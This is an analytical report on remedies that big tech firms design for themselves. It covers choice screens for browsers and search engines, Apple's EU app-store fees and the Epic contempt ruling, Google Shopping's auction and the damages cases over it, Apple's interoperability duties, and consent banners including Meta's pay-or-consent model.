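Russia's screen reached far more people. In 2017, after a ruling by the national competition authority, existing Android users saw it when they updated their phones, and buyers of new phones saw it when they first used them. The screen offered Google, Yandex and Mail.ru. Yandex, a Russian company, already had about 30% of mobile searches, so many users were familiar with an alternative to Google.

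Turkey's competition authority did not use a choice screen, but ordered Google to stop requiring manufacturers to make Google the preset search engine. Google drafted new contracts, as a firm would under a self-designed remedy, but the authority assessed them against the purpose of its order and judged them inadequate. In November 2019 it began fining Google 0.05% of its Turkish turnover for every day that the problems remained. About two months later, Google submitted contracts that the authority accepted. In Europe, by contrast, the choice screen auction ran for about 18 months before Google replaced it.

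Vasquez Duque objects to counting these cases as evidence for choice screens. Turkey's result came from changes to manufacturers' contracts. Huawei, a popular phone brand there affected by US export restrictions, switched its preset search engine to Yandex, which moved many users without asking them. In Russia, the screen was part of a package that also ended Google's exclusive deals and let manufacturers install rival search engines. Political support for a national champion may also have helped Yandex. Only the small European effect can be attributed more or less to a choice screen alone.

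This objection is convincing, and Decarolis and colleagues do not really disagree. They attribute the differences to the number of users covered, local conditions and the design of each remedy, and conclude that a screen can have little effect on competition without a strong challenger.

Vasquez Duque goes further, arguing that forced choices typically change the behaviour of no more than 2% of the people who face them. The evidence does not quite support that, because the studies measure changes in market share across all users, including the many Android owners who never saw a screen. The effect on people who did see one must have been larger, although it was still modest by the working paper's estimates.

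### The DMA screens: one duty, two designs

The DMA allows a closer comparison because it required both Apple and Google to offer users a choice of browser from the same month, and the two firms designed their choice screens differently. The table sets out the designs that *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) describes, with details from Apple's *About the browser choice screen in the EU*.

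| | Apple, first version (iOS 17.4) | Apple, revised version (iOS 18.2) | Google (Android) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees it | Anyone opening Safari for the first time after updating | Anyone whose default browser is Safari, even if they chose before | Mainly buyers of new phones with Chrome as the default |
| Can users put off choosing? | Yes, by tapping "Not Now" | No | No |
| Order of browsers | Random | Random | Five most popular first until August 2024, then random |
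| Home screen afterwards | No automatic change | New choice can take Safari's place | Chrome usually keeps its place |

Akesson and colleagues used data from Mozilla on how many copies of its Firefox browser people used each day in 27 EU countries and 43 others from 2022 to 2025. They compared the change in the EU after March 2024 with the change elsewhere over the same period. This comparison assumes that Firefox use in the EU would have followed a similar path to use elsewhere without the screens, and the trends before March 2024 look broadly alike.

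After the choice screens appeared, Firefox use averaged about 60% higher on iPhones and iPads than it would have been without them, and 6% higher on Android. The monthly estimates, converted to percentages, show that the effect grew over time.

| Time since the duty began | Extra Firefox use on iOS | Extra Firefox use on Android |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 12% | About 0% |
| Month 4 | 57% | 2% |
| Month 9 | 57% | 3% |
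| Month 13 | 98% | 3% |
| Month 15 onwards | 113% | 12% |

Akesson and colleagues think much of the difference between the platforms comes from how many users saw a choice screen. Apple showed its screen to existing users within weeks, while Google's reached people mainly as they replaced their phones. In a survey of smartphone users in five European countries, 36% planned to buy a new phone within a year. Using that figure and allowing for some Samsung phones on which Chrome is not the default, the researchers estimate that Firefox use rose by between 33% and 68% among Android users who saw a screen.

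That range may be too high because it is based on a single year of phone purchases. The 12% estimate covers the period from the fifteenth month onwards, when more people would have bought new phones and seen the screen, so the effect on each of them would have been smaller. Exposure also cannot be cleanly separated from the other differences in the table, such as whether the old browser keeps its place on the home screen.

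The percentages also depend on how many users Firefox started with. Over the study period, it averaged about 870,000 daily users on Apple devices in the EU and 3.9 million on Android. A small user base is easier to double than a large one, and a 12% gain on Android still amounts to several hundred thousand users. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* attributes the smaller Android percentage partly to this higher base.

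Mozilla has an interest in the results. It supplied the data, two of the seven researchers work there, and it funded an earlier project by four of the others. The researchers disclose all this, and their comparison with 43 other countries is a far better test than a count of downloads. But their data cover only Firefox, so they cannot tell whether its new users came from Safari, Chrome or another small browser, or how other rivals fared. Apple's list includes Chrome, so some people may have moved from one gatekeeper's browser to another's.

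Vasquez Duque studied the same law's effect on market share, using web-traffic data up to early 2025. The DMA reduced Chrome's share by about 1.8 percentage points and Google Search's by 0.56. Firefox and Opera gained the most among browsers, but each gained less than half a point. The two studies are compatible, because Firefox could double its use on iPhones and still hold a tiny part of the market. Whether the choice screens succeeded depends on the goal. They have helped people who want a different browser to get one and given smaller companies a way to reach users, but they have not seriously weakened the leading products.

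Vasquez Duque's data also end before most of the later growth in Firefox use. Google had been showing a search choice screen on new Android phones since 2020, so the DMA had less left to change in search than in browsers.

### How Apple's screen changed, and what remains in dispute

Apple's first screen offered users a choice of browser but made it easy to avoid choosing. Tapping "Not Now" kept Safari, while tapping another browser opened its App Store page, where the user still had to install it. The Commission opened an investigation in March 2024, within weeks of the screen's appearance, and closed it in April 2025 after Apple revised the design.

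Apple announced the revisions in August 2024 and released them with iOS 18.2 that December. Users now have to scroll through the whole list before they choose, and the screen downloads and opens the browser they pick. If Safari is on the first page of the home screen or in the Dock (the row of apps at the bottom), the chosen browser replaces Safari there unless the chosen browser already has its own place. Only users who pick Safari have to choose again when they move to a new device. Apple also agreed to give developers data on how their browsers perform on the choice screen.

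The monthly estimates for Firefox suggest that these revisions mattered. The effect on iOS had stayed between 55% and 60% for about six months. It began to climb after Apple released the new version in the tenth month, and reached 98% by the thirteenth. Because the company, the devices and the legal duty stayed the same, this is better evidence that design matters than the comparison between Apple and Google. But the same update also showed the screen to millions of Safari users for a second time, so some of the increase might have occurred even with the old design.

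Apple's screen improved after the Commission intervened, as Google's Android screen had in 2021. But both companies began with versions that protected their own products more than they needed to, and replacing Google's auction took over a year. The Commission could have spotted the "Not Now" button or the per-installation charge before launch by asking how each feature would affect the firm's own share. Finding out how much each feature matters is harder. Researchers have tested screen designs in surveys and interviews, although Vasquez Duque doubts that people give a real screen as much attention as one in a paid study.

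In late 2026 the argument has moved partly to what happens after people choose a browser. Mozilla wants it to be easier for users to import their data into a new browser, and wants them to be able to switch with one click. The campaign group Open Web Advocacy has organised an open letter calling for real competition between browsers and web apps on Apple's devices. Its signatories include consumer groups, publishers and the start-up investor Y Combinator. According to Open Web Advocacy's *Commission Responds, Declares Browser Competition a Digital Markets Act Priority* (2026), the Commission replied that browser competition is a priority under the DMA and that it is in talks to ensure rivals "can effectively compete" with Safari.

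Coverage of desktop computers is also disputed. Mozilla estimates that about 310 million desktops and laptops in the EU offer no equivalent choice of browser. These include Windows computers, where Microsoft's commitment to show a choice screen expired in 2014.

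## What happens when the firm sets the price of compliance?

Some remedies require a firm to give competitors something it used to keep for itself, such as the right to sell iPhone apps or a place at the top of a search page. If the firm designs the remedy, it often sets the price too, and a high enough price can make the new option hardly worth using.

The DMA gives gatekeepers more freedom over pricing under some duties than under others. Apple must make its devices work with other companies' products free of charge. It must also let developers tell customers about outside offers without charging them for it, although it may charge a fee for bringing a developer a new customer. The DMA also requires Apple to allow rival app stores, but doesn't specify a price.

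### Four versions of Apple's EU terms

Before 2024, iPhone users in the EU got their apps from Apple's App Store, and Apple took 30% of most digital sales, or 15% from smaller developers. In January 2024 Apple announced that it would allow rival stores and payment systems. Developers who wanted to use them had to accept new terms, which lowered the commission but added a Core Technology Fee of €0.50 for each "first annual install" above one million.

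A first annual install was the first time in twelve months that an account installed or updated an app, so the developer of a popular app could owe the fee without gaining any new users. The fee also covered copies from the App Store, so a developer who wanted to try a rival store risked owing it on all its existing users. Anyone who opened a rival store paid the fee from the store's first installation and initially needed a €1 million letter of credit from a bank.

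Apple softened these terms within months. It exempted developers with no revenue, gave small businesses three years of relief and accepted other evidence of financial stability. It then revised its charges for linking to outside offers, which led to the first fine.

| Announced | What Apple allowed | Main charges |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Rival stores and payment systems | 17% in the App Store, 3% more for Apple's payment system, €0.50 per first annual install above one million |
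| August 2024 | More freedom to link to outside offers | 5% on a new customer's purchases in the first year, plus up to 20% for store services |
| June 2025 | Fewer limits on links | 2% for new customers, 5% or 13% for store services, plus a per-install fee or a 5% commission |
| August 2026 | Apple's payment system alongside others, and more firms eligible to run stores | 5% to 26% of digital sales, depending on the route |

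In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers could steer customers to outside offers. The fine did not cover the per-install fee, which the Commission was examining separately. In June Apple responded by relaxing the restrictions, but it also split its store services into two tiers and included conveniences such as automatic updates only in the more expensive one. The new percentage fees could total 20%. Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) describes a pattern in which Apple added new terms each time it opened up, and those terms helped it keep its position.

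Apple had planned to move everyone to a single set of terms by January 2026 but did so only on 1 October. Apple (2026) gives these rates.

| How the customer buys | Standard rate | Reduced rate |
|---|---|---|
| App Store app, Apple's payment system | 26% | 15% |
| App Store app, another payment system | 20% | 10% |
| App Store app, link to a website | 15% | 10% |
| App from a rival store or the web | 5% | None listed |

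The reduced rates apply to developers in Apple's programmes for small businesses, mini apps and video partners. The rate for subscriptions bought through Apple's payment system also falls to 15% after their first year.

### Who gains when Apple charges for sales

The developer of a free, ad-funded app with two million first annual installs would have owed €500,000 a year under the 2024 terms, once any temporary relief had run out, because the fee was €0.50 for each install above one million. Under the new terms the developer would owe nothing, because the fee is 5% of digital sales and the app has none.

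That fee gave the developer a strong reason to stay on Apple's old terms, under which it paid no commission on a free app but could not use a rival store. Apple could thus permit rival stores while making it expensive for developers to offer them the most popular free apps, which a new store needs to attract users.

Other developers are worse off under the change. The table compares the two charges for apps sold outside the App Store, excluding the relief for small businesses.

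| App | Per-install fee | 5% commission |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million installs, no digital sales | €500,000 | €0 |
| 2 million installs, €10 million in sales | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| 2 million installs, €30 million in sales | €500,000 | €1.5 million |
| 800,000 installs, €2 million in sales | €0 | €100,000 |

For an app with more than one million installs, the commission costs more than the fee once annual sales exceed €10 for each install over the million. Below one million installs, the fee was zero, so developers of any app with digital sales now pay more.

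Within the App Store, whether a developer pays more or less depends on its previous terms. Apple said that most developers could pay less, according to The Irish Times' *Apple introduces App Store changes* (2026). For developers on the traditional terms, the standard rate has fallen from 30% to 26%. But developers who had accepted the 2024 terms paid 20% with Apple's payment system, so those with fewer than a million installs may now pay more.

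Paulo Trezentos, who runs the rival store Aptoide, welcomed the end of the per-install fee and told Xinhua that the change could make competition fairer between developers with different business models. Alex Moore of Open Web Advocacy objected that a 5% charge on competitors' sales still gives Apple a major advantage. If a rival store takes 10%, the developer pays 15% in total, the same as a small developer already pays in the App Store, which has many more customers.

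Apple defends its commissions as payment for the many ways it creates value for developers. This is a reasonable argument for charging something, since apps outside the App Store still rely on Apple's software tools and operating system. But it does not show that 5% is the right amount, and Apple did not publish its costs with the new rates. Without those figures, the Commission cannot easily tell a fair payment from one that keeps rival stores small.

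Apple's other defence is security. It points out that apps downloaded from the web have no store operator overseeing them, so a malicious developer could harm users for a long time before anyone noticed. It therefore still puts every outside app through Notarization, a basic check for serious threats. The security argument supports that check much better than it supports a commission, because Apple charges the same commission however safe the app is.

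Apple says the new terms resolve its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and alternative distribution. The Commission welcomed them and said it would monitor how Apple carries them out. The published rates will be easy to monitor, but the better evidence will be whether popular apps appear in rival stores and whether people install those stores.

### Epic v. Apple: a link that saved developers nothing

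Apple faced a similar order in the United States. Epic Games, which makes the game Fortnite, sued in 2020 over the App Store's rules. In September 2021 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in northern California, rejected most of Epic's claims but found that Apple had broken the state's unfair competition law by stopping developers from pointing customers to other ways to pay. In her injunction, she prohibited Apple from banning buttons, links or other "calls to action" that directed customers to those alternatives, but did not mention commissions.

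The injunction took effect in January 2024, after the Supreme Court declined to hear the original case. American Companies reports that Apple then allowed links but charged 27% on anything a customer bought within seven days of clicking one, compared with the usual 30% in the app. On a $100 purchase, a developer saved $3 in commission but had to pay its own card-processing costs, which could easily use up the saving.

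Apple also restricted where the links could appear and what they looked like. A developer could place a link on only one page of the app, away from the page where customers normally bought things, and could not style it as a prominent button. Tapping it brought up a full-screen warning that the customer was leaving for an external website and that Apple was not responsible for the privacy or security of purchases there. By May 2024, only 34 of roughly 136,000 developers had applied to use links.

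Epic returned to court, and the judge ordered Apple to hand over internal documents, which she described in her contempt ruling of April 2025. Apple had modelled its options and knew that links without a commission could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars or more. It also knew that developers' outside costs would probably exceed the three-point discount. Phil Schiller, who ran the App Store, had argued against the commission, but the chief executive, Tim Cook, sided with the finance team. Employees working on the warning discussed how to make it more frightening, and one noted that "external website" sounded scary. The judge also found that a finance executive had lied under oath about when Apple chose the 27% rate.

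These documents show directly how a firm can use its better information. Apple could estimate how developers would respond to each design, and it chose one that it expected few of them to use. Regulators rarely see such records, but the court could have found the main problem without them by adding the cost of card processing to Apple's 27% commission and comparing the total with its usual 30%.

The judge held Apple in civil contempt, banned any commission on purchases outside the app and referred the matter to prosecutors. Within about a week, Spotify and Amazon's Kindle app had added ways for American customers to buy on their websites. The order removed the fee and the design restrictions together, so their quick response does not show which had mattered more.

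The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but ruled that a permanent ban on any commission went too far. It sent the case back so the lower court could consider a fee based on Apple's costs. *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Apple collects no commission on these purchases in the meantime.

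### Can a court punish a breach of an order's spirit?

Apple's defence relies on the wording of the injunction. In a brief to the Supreme Court, Apple (2026) quotes the Ninth Circuit's observation that the text "does not address commissions at all". The Ninth Circuit still held that a party can be in contempt for violating an injunction's spirit. Apple calls this a "recipe for abuse" (MacRumors, 2026) because a company could be punished for doing something no judge had prohibited.

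In June 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a judge can find contempt when the order does not mention the conduct, or only when the order clearly and unambiguously forbids it (U.S. Supreme Court, *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). Justice Elena Kagan refused in August to halt the lower-court proceedings, and the Court will hear argument on 11 January 2027 (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026).

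The Supreme Court's answer will determine how far American courts can use contempt against firms that comply only in appearance. Apple has a fair point that firms need to know what an order prohibits, particularly when the penalty is severe. But no judge can list every charge or screen a company might invent, and a firm that designs its own compliance has time to look for gaps in the order. If Apple wins, judges will probably have to write longer orders that deal with price and presentation in advance. Crowell's *U.S. Supreme Court Will Consider Challenge to Contempt Order* notes that the decision will matter for antitrust settlements with the federal government as well as for orders made after a trial.

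The DMA requires gatekeepers to show that their measures work, and a fee that the law does not mention can still be a breach if it defeats the purpose of a duty. This leaves firms less certain about which fees are allowed.

### Google's shopping auction

Google proposed paid access for rivals before any regulator had found a breach. The Commission was concerned that Google favoured its own specialised results, such as those for shopping, over competing services. In April 2013 Google offered to label its results more clearly and show links to three rivals near them. Comments in the market test were largely negative, and Google revised the offer in October 2013 and again in February 2014.

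Google's third offer would have shown three rivals in a format comparable to its own. Rivals would have bid for their places wherever Google charged businesses to appear in its specialised results, as it did in shopping. Commissioner Almunia was at first ready to accept the offer. Complainants argued that they would be paying Google for visibility they deserved on merit, and by September 2014 Almunia had asked Google for further improvements. The talks failed, and his successor, Margrethe Vestager, brought formal charges in 2015.

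In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison-shopping service, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024 (Euronews, 2026). Comparison-shopping services show prices for the same product across many shops. Google had 90 days to end the abuse but could choose how, and it chose another auction.

From 28 September 2017, rival services could bid for space in the Shopping Unit, the box of product pictures and prices at the top of the results page. A small link under each advertisement named the service that had placed it. Google's own service bid too, and Google said it would run that service as a separate business competing on the same terms.

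The auction is less equal than those terms suggest. Suppose a shop pays a comparison service €0.50 for each click, and Google's service bids €0.45. Real auctions also depend on the quality of the advertisement, but if the highest bid wins, a rival must bid more than €0.45 and so keeps less than €0.05 per click. If Google's service wins, its payment goes to another part of the same company. Either way, Google's search business collects most of the value of the click. A rival pays nothing when a user clicks on its ordinary search result.

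As evidence of success, Google says the number of comparison sites using its shopping results rose from seven to more than 1,500 by late 2025, according to COINTURK FINANCE. Counting participants has the same weakness as counting browser downloads, because a site can place advertisements for shops without attracting visitors of its own. People who click a product picture in the box usually go straight to the shop and may never notice which comparison service placed the advertisement.

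### Did rivals' traffic recover?

Two courts have since examined the auction in damages cases. Idealo, a German comparison site, sued in Berlin, and PriceRunner, a Swedish one that now belongs to the payments company Klarna, sued in Stockholm. Google argued that the abuse had ended in September 2017, but both courts disagreed.

In November 2025 the Berlin court found that the abuse had continued until at least the end of 2023. Wolters Kluwer's *Google Shopping v. Idealo* explains that few users clicked the links to rival services and most saw the Shopping Unit as Google's own. The court reached the same view of a second format that Google introduced in 2019, which advertised comparison sites instead of individual products. It awarded Idealo about €465 million including interest, far less than the €3.3 billion Idealo had sought.

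On 1 July 2026, the Patent and Market Court in Stockholm ordered Google to pay PriceRunner about 14.3 billion Swedish kronor (roughly €1.3 billion) in damages, before interest (*Google is to pay damages to PriceRunner*, 2026). PriceRunner had to prove that the abuse continued after the Commission's decision, because the decision covered only the period before Google's changes.

It succeeded partly because much of the page had stayed the same. Wolters Kluwer's *Did Google's 2017 'fix' Actually Fix Anything?* reports that the box remained at the top and that Google confirmed making no material change to the algorithms that pushed rivals down the ordinary results. Unpaid visits from Google to rival services stayed low after September 2017, while traffic through Google's box kept growing. PriceRunner relied partly on independent studies to show this because Google declined to produce its own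 traffic figures.

Rivals' low traffic, together with the unchanged page layout and algorithms, is strong evidence that the auction had not restored equal treatment. The traffic alone would not be enough, because shopping habits changed over those years and rivals might have lost visitors for other reasons. The court thought it impossible to reconstruct reliably what would have happened without the abuse, and estimated the damages instead.

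Both sides have appealed in Berlin, and Google has said that it disagrees with the Stockholm ruling and is considering its options.

The Commission told the Stockholm court that it had never taken a position on whether the auction complied. It had kept telling Google which further changes it wanted, and it had taken the coming DMA into account in its monitoring. Google's rivals therefore spent more than six years under a remedy that no regulator had approved or rejected. A market test in 2017 would probably have drawn some of the objections that the courts later accepted, because rivals had already raised them against the 2014 proposal.

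### Google's search page under the DMA

The DMA has prohibited Google from ranking its own services above similar services from other companies since March 2024. Google made some changes to its results page by that deadline. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) records that a year later Google still considered those changes sufficient and had made no more. Google and the Commission had met ten times by July 2025, according to PPC Land, and Google's 2026 compliance report again listed no further changes.

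On 23 July 2026 the Commission found Google in breach and fined it €460 million. It identified nine services that Google favoured, including shopping, flights, hotels and sports results. PPC Land describes a part of the Commission's reasoning that is directly relevant to the auction. If Google requires rivals, without good reason, to become its business partners to get equal prominence, they become suppliers to Google's service and are not treated equally.

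The Commission did not have to show that the breach had harmed anyone. This makes a case easier to prove than under competition law, but it also means the decision contains no measure of rivals' losses that could later help show whether a new design works. The breach had still lasted about 28 months by the time of the decision, and the fine equalled 0.13% of the annual turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, or less than half a day's revenue. The threat of further penalties, up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, may matter more.

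In a second decision that day, the Commission fined Google €430 million over its Play Store. It accepted that Google may charge for finding a developer a new customer, but objected to the amount and to how long Google kept charging (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Google responded with a security argument much like Apple's, raising the concern that the required changes would let apps get around its review process (Rao, *Google is facing a $1 billion fine*, 2026).

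For search, the Commission again let Google choose how to comply. Google could give rivals' services the same prominence as its own or take that prominence away from its own. In September 2026 it introduced a redesigned search results page across the European Economic Area. *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA* (Southern, 2026) describes revised units for comparison services and new ones for direct suppliers, covering searches for hotels, flights, transport and products. Services such as Booking.com and Expedia can now appear above Google's own (Mehta, 2026, *Google Search is being forced to change*).

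Google warned users that the new page would be worse. It had already argued that its travel features let people book with hotels and airlines without paying an intermediary, and that removing them had reduced bookings. If true, this would hurt businesses that the law is also meant to help. However, Stanciuc (2026), in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*, points out that every figure behind the warning comes from Google.

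Even accurate figures would not show that the law made the loss unavoidable, because Google chose the design. A company can comply clumsily and blame the regulator for the result, though nothing published so far shows that Google did this. Independent tests of several layouts, measuring how easily people find what they want and how often they reach a rival, would help show whether the loss was avoidable. The Commission has described Google's proposed changes for shopping, hotels and flights as substantial progress and is still assessing others.

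### When the Commission writes the measures

The Commission took a more direct approach to connected devices. Smartwatches and headphones from other companies often work less well with an iPhone than Apple's own do, because Apple reserves some features of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, for its own devices. The Commission opened specification proceedings in September 2024, consulted outsiders on draft measures that December and adopted two decisions on 19 March 2025. The process took six months, the period set by the DMA.

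The first decision covers nine features. Apple must, for example, let other brands' watches display iPhone notifications, let their headphones pair as easily as AirPods and switch automatically between devices, and give other products access to fast direct Wi-Fi connections. Each feature must work as effectively for other companies' products as for Apple's own, and the decision sets deadlines over successive versions of iOS.

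The second decision deals with requests for features that the first does not list. Apple had designed its own procedure for handling them. The Commission required better technical documentation, regular updates to developers and a more predictable timetable, so that Apple could not simply let a request wait.

These decisions make the problems in the other cases much less likely. The DMA sets the price at zero. Apple still writes the code, but the Commission decided beforehand what the code must achieve. A watchmaker can test whether notifications arrive and compare its product with an Apple Watch.

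Apple challenged the decisions in the EU's General Court, arguing that they force it to give its technology away to companies that do not face the same rules. It also argued that they threaten privacy, because notifications and lists of Wi-Fi networks can reveal a great deal about a person. The privacy concern is serious, since encryption protects a message on its way to a watch but does not control what the watch's maker does with it afterwards. Apple has also delayed some new features in the EU, saying that it could not safely offer them to other companies' devices. Detailed measures can therefore leave users worse off, although Apple decides which features to hold back.

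The comparison with the fee cases has limits. The Commission could write precise measures for watches and headphones because it could use the performance of Apple's own products as a standard, but there is no similar standard for a fair fee. Working notification software also does not prove that the market has become more competitive. That would require evidence that people find other brands' devices more useful and buy more of them.

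The Commission has since used the same power on Google. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) summarises the July 2026 measures, which aim to give competing AI services the same access to Android features as Google's Gemini and to give rival search engines data that only Google can collect at scale. Under the DMA, the Android access must be free, but Google may charge for the search data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, so the price may again determine how many rivals can use the data.

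## Do consent flows designed by firms give people a real choice?

A consent flow is the sequence of screens through which a service asks people to agree to the use of their data. Many online services earn more when people agree, and they design these screens themselves. Consent flows are unusual among self-designed remedies because the user's click creates the legal permission, so a firm that can influence the click can influence how much the law allows it to do.

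### What EU law counts as consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, defines consent as a free, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of a person's wishes. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The older ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a website stores or reads most information on someone's device, including advertising cookies, which are small files that let companies recognise a browser on later visits.

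| Requirement | What it means | A design that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Free | People can refuse without losing out | The site blocks anyone who refuses advertising cookies |
| Specific | People can agree to one purpose and refuse another | The only button covers advertising, research and data sales |
| Informed | People can understand what will happen to their data | The screen praises personalised ads but leaves out the tracking |
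| Unambiguous | People take a clear action | The site ticks the box in advance |
| Easy to withdraw | Changing one's mind takes no more effort than agreeing | Agreeing takes one click, withdrawing takes six |

The firm must be able to prove that it obtained valid consent. The EU's highest court has held that people must be able to work out the consequences of agreeing easily, as BEUC's *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026) recounts.

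The DMA also requires gatekeepers to get consent before combining personal data from different services, and to offer a less personalised but equivalent service to people who refuse. Gatekeepers may not use interface design to undermine either duty. Several other DMA duties also work only if users take some action, which is why European Parliament (2026) calls interface design central to the law's effectiveness.

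No authority could draft a consent screen for every website and app, so the law sets conditions and lets each firm choose the wording, colours and order of the buttons.

### How a click on a banner reaches an advertiser

Many websites get their cookie banner from a supplier known as a consent management platform. Many of these suppliers follow the Transparency and Consent Framework, a standard launched in 2018 by IAB Europe, the advertising industry's trade association. The framework passes on a visitor's choice in four steps.

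1. The banner lists purposes, such as building an advertising profile, and the companies that want to use the data.
2. The banner's software converts the visitor's answers into a line of code called the TC String and stores it in the browser.
3. When the site has advertising space to sell, it sends potential buyers a request for bids, with the TC String attached.
4. Each company that receives the request reads the string to find out whether it may use the visitor's data, and for what.

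The string records a refusal but does not enforce it. The framework relies on each company along the chain to read the string correctly and obey it.

In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority ruled that the framework broke the GDPR. It found that the banners described data uses too vaguely for people to understand, and that IAB Europe shared legal responsibility for the system. It fined the association €250,000 and gave it two months to propose a plan to fix the problems. IAB Europe therefore wrote the remedy for its own standard, and the authority approved the plan in January 2023 while an appeal was under way.

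The Belgian court hearing the appeal had asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance. In March 2024 the Court of Justice held that a TC String is personal data if someone can link it to an identifier such as an internet address. It also held that IAB Europe can be jointly responsible for the strings, but is not automatically responsible for what advertisers do with the data afterwards.

The Market Court in Brussels applied this guidance in May 2025. It annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds but confirmed the fine and IAB Europe's joint responsibility for how participants create and use the strings. It rejected the authority's view that IAB Europe was also responsible for the bidding that follows. A regulator can therefore hold the organisation that writes the standard responsible for how banners record consent, but it still has to examine the companies that receive the data to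 check whether advertisers respect people's choices.

### What experiments and site surveys found

Dark patterns are designs that steer people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), an early and influential study by Midas Nouwens and colleagues, examined consent banners from the five most popular suppliers on 680 of the UK's most visited websites. Only 11.8% met three minimum conditions: no boxes were ticked in advance, refusing was as easy as accepting, and continued browsing did not count as agreement.

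They then ran an experiment with 40 people, who installed a browser extension that showed them different banners as they browsed. Removing the reject button from the first screen, so that refusing took an extra step, raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing more detailed options on the first screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

Forty people is a small sample, so the exact figures are uncertain. But *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), an earlier and much larger study by Christine Utz and colleagues, also found large design effects when it tested banners on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. More people accepted tracking when they had a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. However, low consent rates can partly reflect inertia, since many people ignore a banner when they can.

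Both experiments measured what people clicked, while *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (2020), by Célestin Matte, Nataliia Bielova and Cristiana Santos, examined what websites did with the answer. The researchers checked 1,426 European sites that used the Transparency and Consent Framework. On 141 of them, the banner recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything, and 27 sites recorded consent after the visitor had explicitly refused. The researchers tested 560 sites more thoroughly and found at least one violation on 54% of them. Visitors could see the most common fault, options selected in advance, but they would not normally have noticed the wrongly recorded consent, because it was in the stored string.

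Five years later, Nouwens and another team published a far larger survey, *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (2025), covering about 254,000 websites in 31 countries. Two thirds of the sites had a consent banner, but only 15% of the banners met the minimum conditions, mostly because the others lacked a reject option. The 15% figure cannot be compared directly with the 11.8% from 2020, because the countries, sites and methods differ, but it gives little reason to think banners had improved much.

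The researchers found little evidence that guidance and fines had raised compliance across the web. The supplier of the banner mattered more, accounting for 18% of the variation in compliance. Three suppliers provided 37% of the banners, so a regulator could change the banners on many websites by persuading a few companies to alter their standard designs.

Regulators have had clearer results when they ordered firms to change a specific screen. In January 2022 France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because accepting cookies took one click and refusing them took several. Google began adding a "Reject all" button in Europe that spring.

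The UK's Information Commissioner's Office was more systematic: it reviewed the country's 200 most visited websites, raised concerns with 134 of them, and then extended the review to the top 1,000. In December 2025 it reported that more than 95% of the 1,000 sites met its expectations. This is the regulator's own count, and a visible reject button does not prove that a site obeys it. Still, the result suggests that companies fix their consent banners when they expect a regulator to check them.

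### Two proposals for changing the rules

In November 2025 the Commission proposed new cookie rules as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. People could refuse with a single click, and a site could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months. People could also set their preference once in their browser, which would send it to each website automatically. Media companies would not have to follow the browser's signal, because they depend heavily on advertising.

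The single-click rule would directly address the missing reject button. The browser signal would go further by taking much of the design of consent flows away from websites. It would also give more influence to browser makers, and the two largest, Google and Apple, have their own advertising businesses.

The Commission's second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, covers a wider range of interfaces. Benton (2026) reports in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* that the Commission presented it on 11 November 2026 and that its targets include subscription traps and addictive design. A separate enforcement reform could allow fines of up to 6% of a company's annual global turnover.

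### Meta's versions of "pay or consent"

Meta long argued that it could personalise advertising on Facebook and Instagram without asking for consent, first because advertising was part of its contract with users and later because it had a legitimate business interest. Regulators and the EU's highest court rejected these arguments in 2023. That November, shortly before the DMA's duties took effect, Meta let users either accept personalised ads or pay for a version without ads, starting at about €13 a month on mobile, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Offers Less Personalised Ads for EU Users to Appease Regulators*.

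Meta has since changed the consent flow several times. The table shows the three main versions and the objections to them.

| Introduced | Options | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Pay for no ads, or accept fully personalised ads | No free version that uses less data |
| November 2024 | The same, plus less personalised ads on a later screen | Many users probably never reached the later screen |
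| January 2026 | The same three options, with a revised sequence of screens | The less personalised option still comes later and includes ad breaks |

The European Commission opened a case against Meta in March 2024 (*Commission decision opening proceedings pursuant to Article 20(1)*, 2024). That July it reached the preliminary view that Meta's two-option model broke the DMA, and on 23 April 2025 it confirmed the breach and fined Meta €200 million. The Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) gives two reasons: Meta did not offer users an otherwise equivalent option that used less of their data, and users could not freely consent to Meta combining their data.

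The fine covers only March to November 2024. By the time of the decision, Meta had introduced its second version, and the Commission had asked for evidence of how it worked in practice (European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*).

In that version, a user who declined to pay saw a message saying they were "all set". The choice between more and less personalised ads came after it. BEUC thinks a large majority stopped at the message. It inferred this from the design and did not measure it, but Meta could easily have tested it by counting how many people reached each screen.

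After the decision, Meta faced the threat of further penalties. It made small changes in June 2025 and promised larger ones that December. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) describes the promise as the first time Meta's social networks had offered such a choice. Yet Meta had nominally offered less personalised ads for more than a year, so the Commission probably regarded the earlier option as too hard to find to count as an effective choice.

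### Has the January 2026 version fixed the problem?

Meta removed the "all set" message, which BEUC acknowledges as an improvement. Its remaining objections vary in strength.

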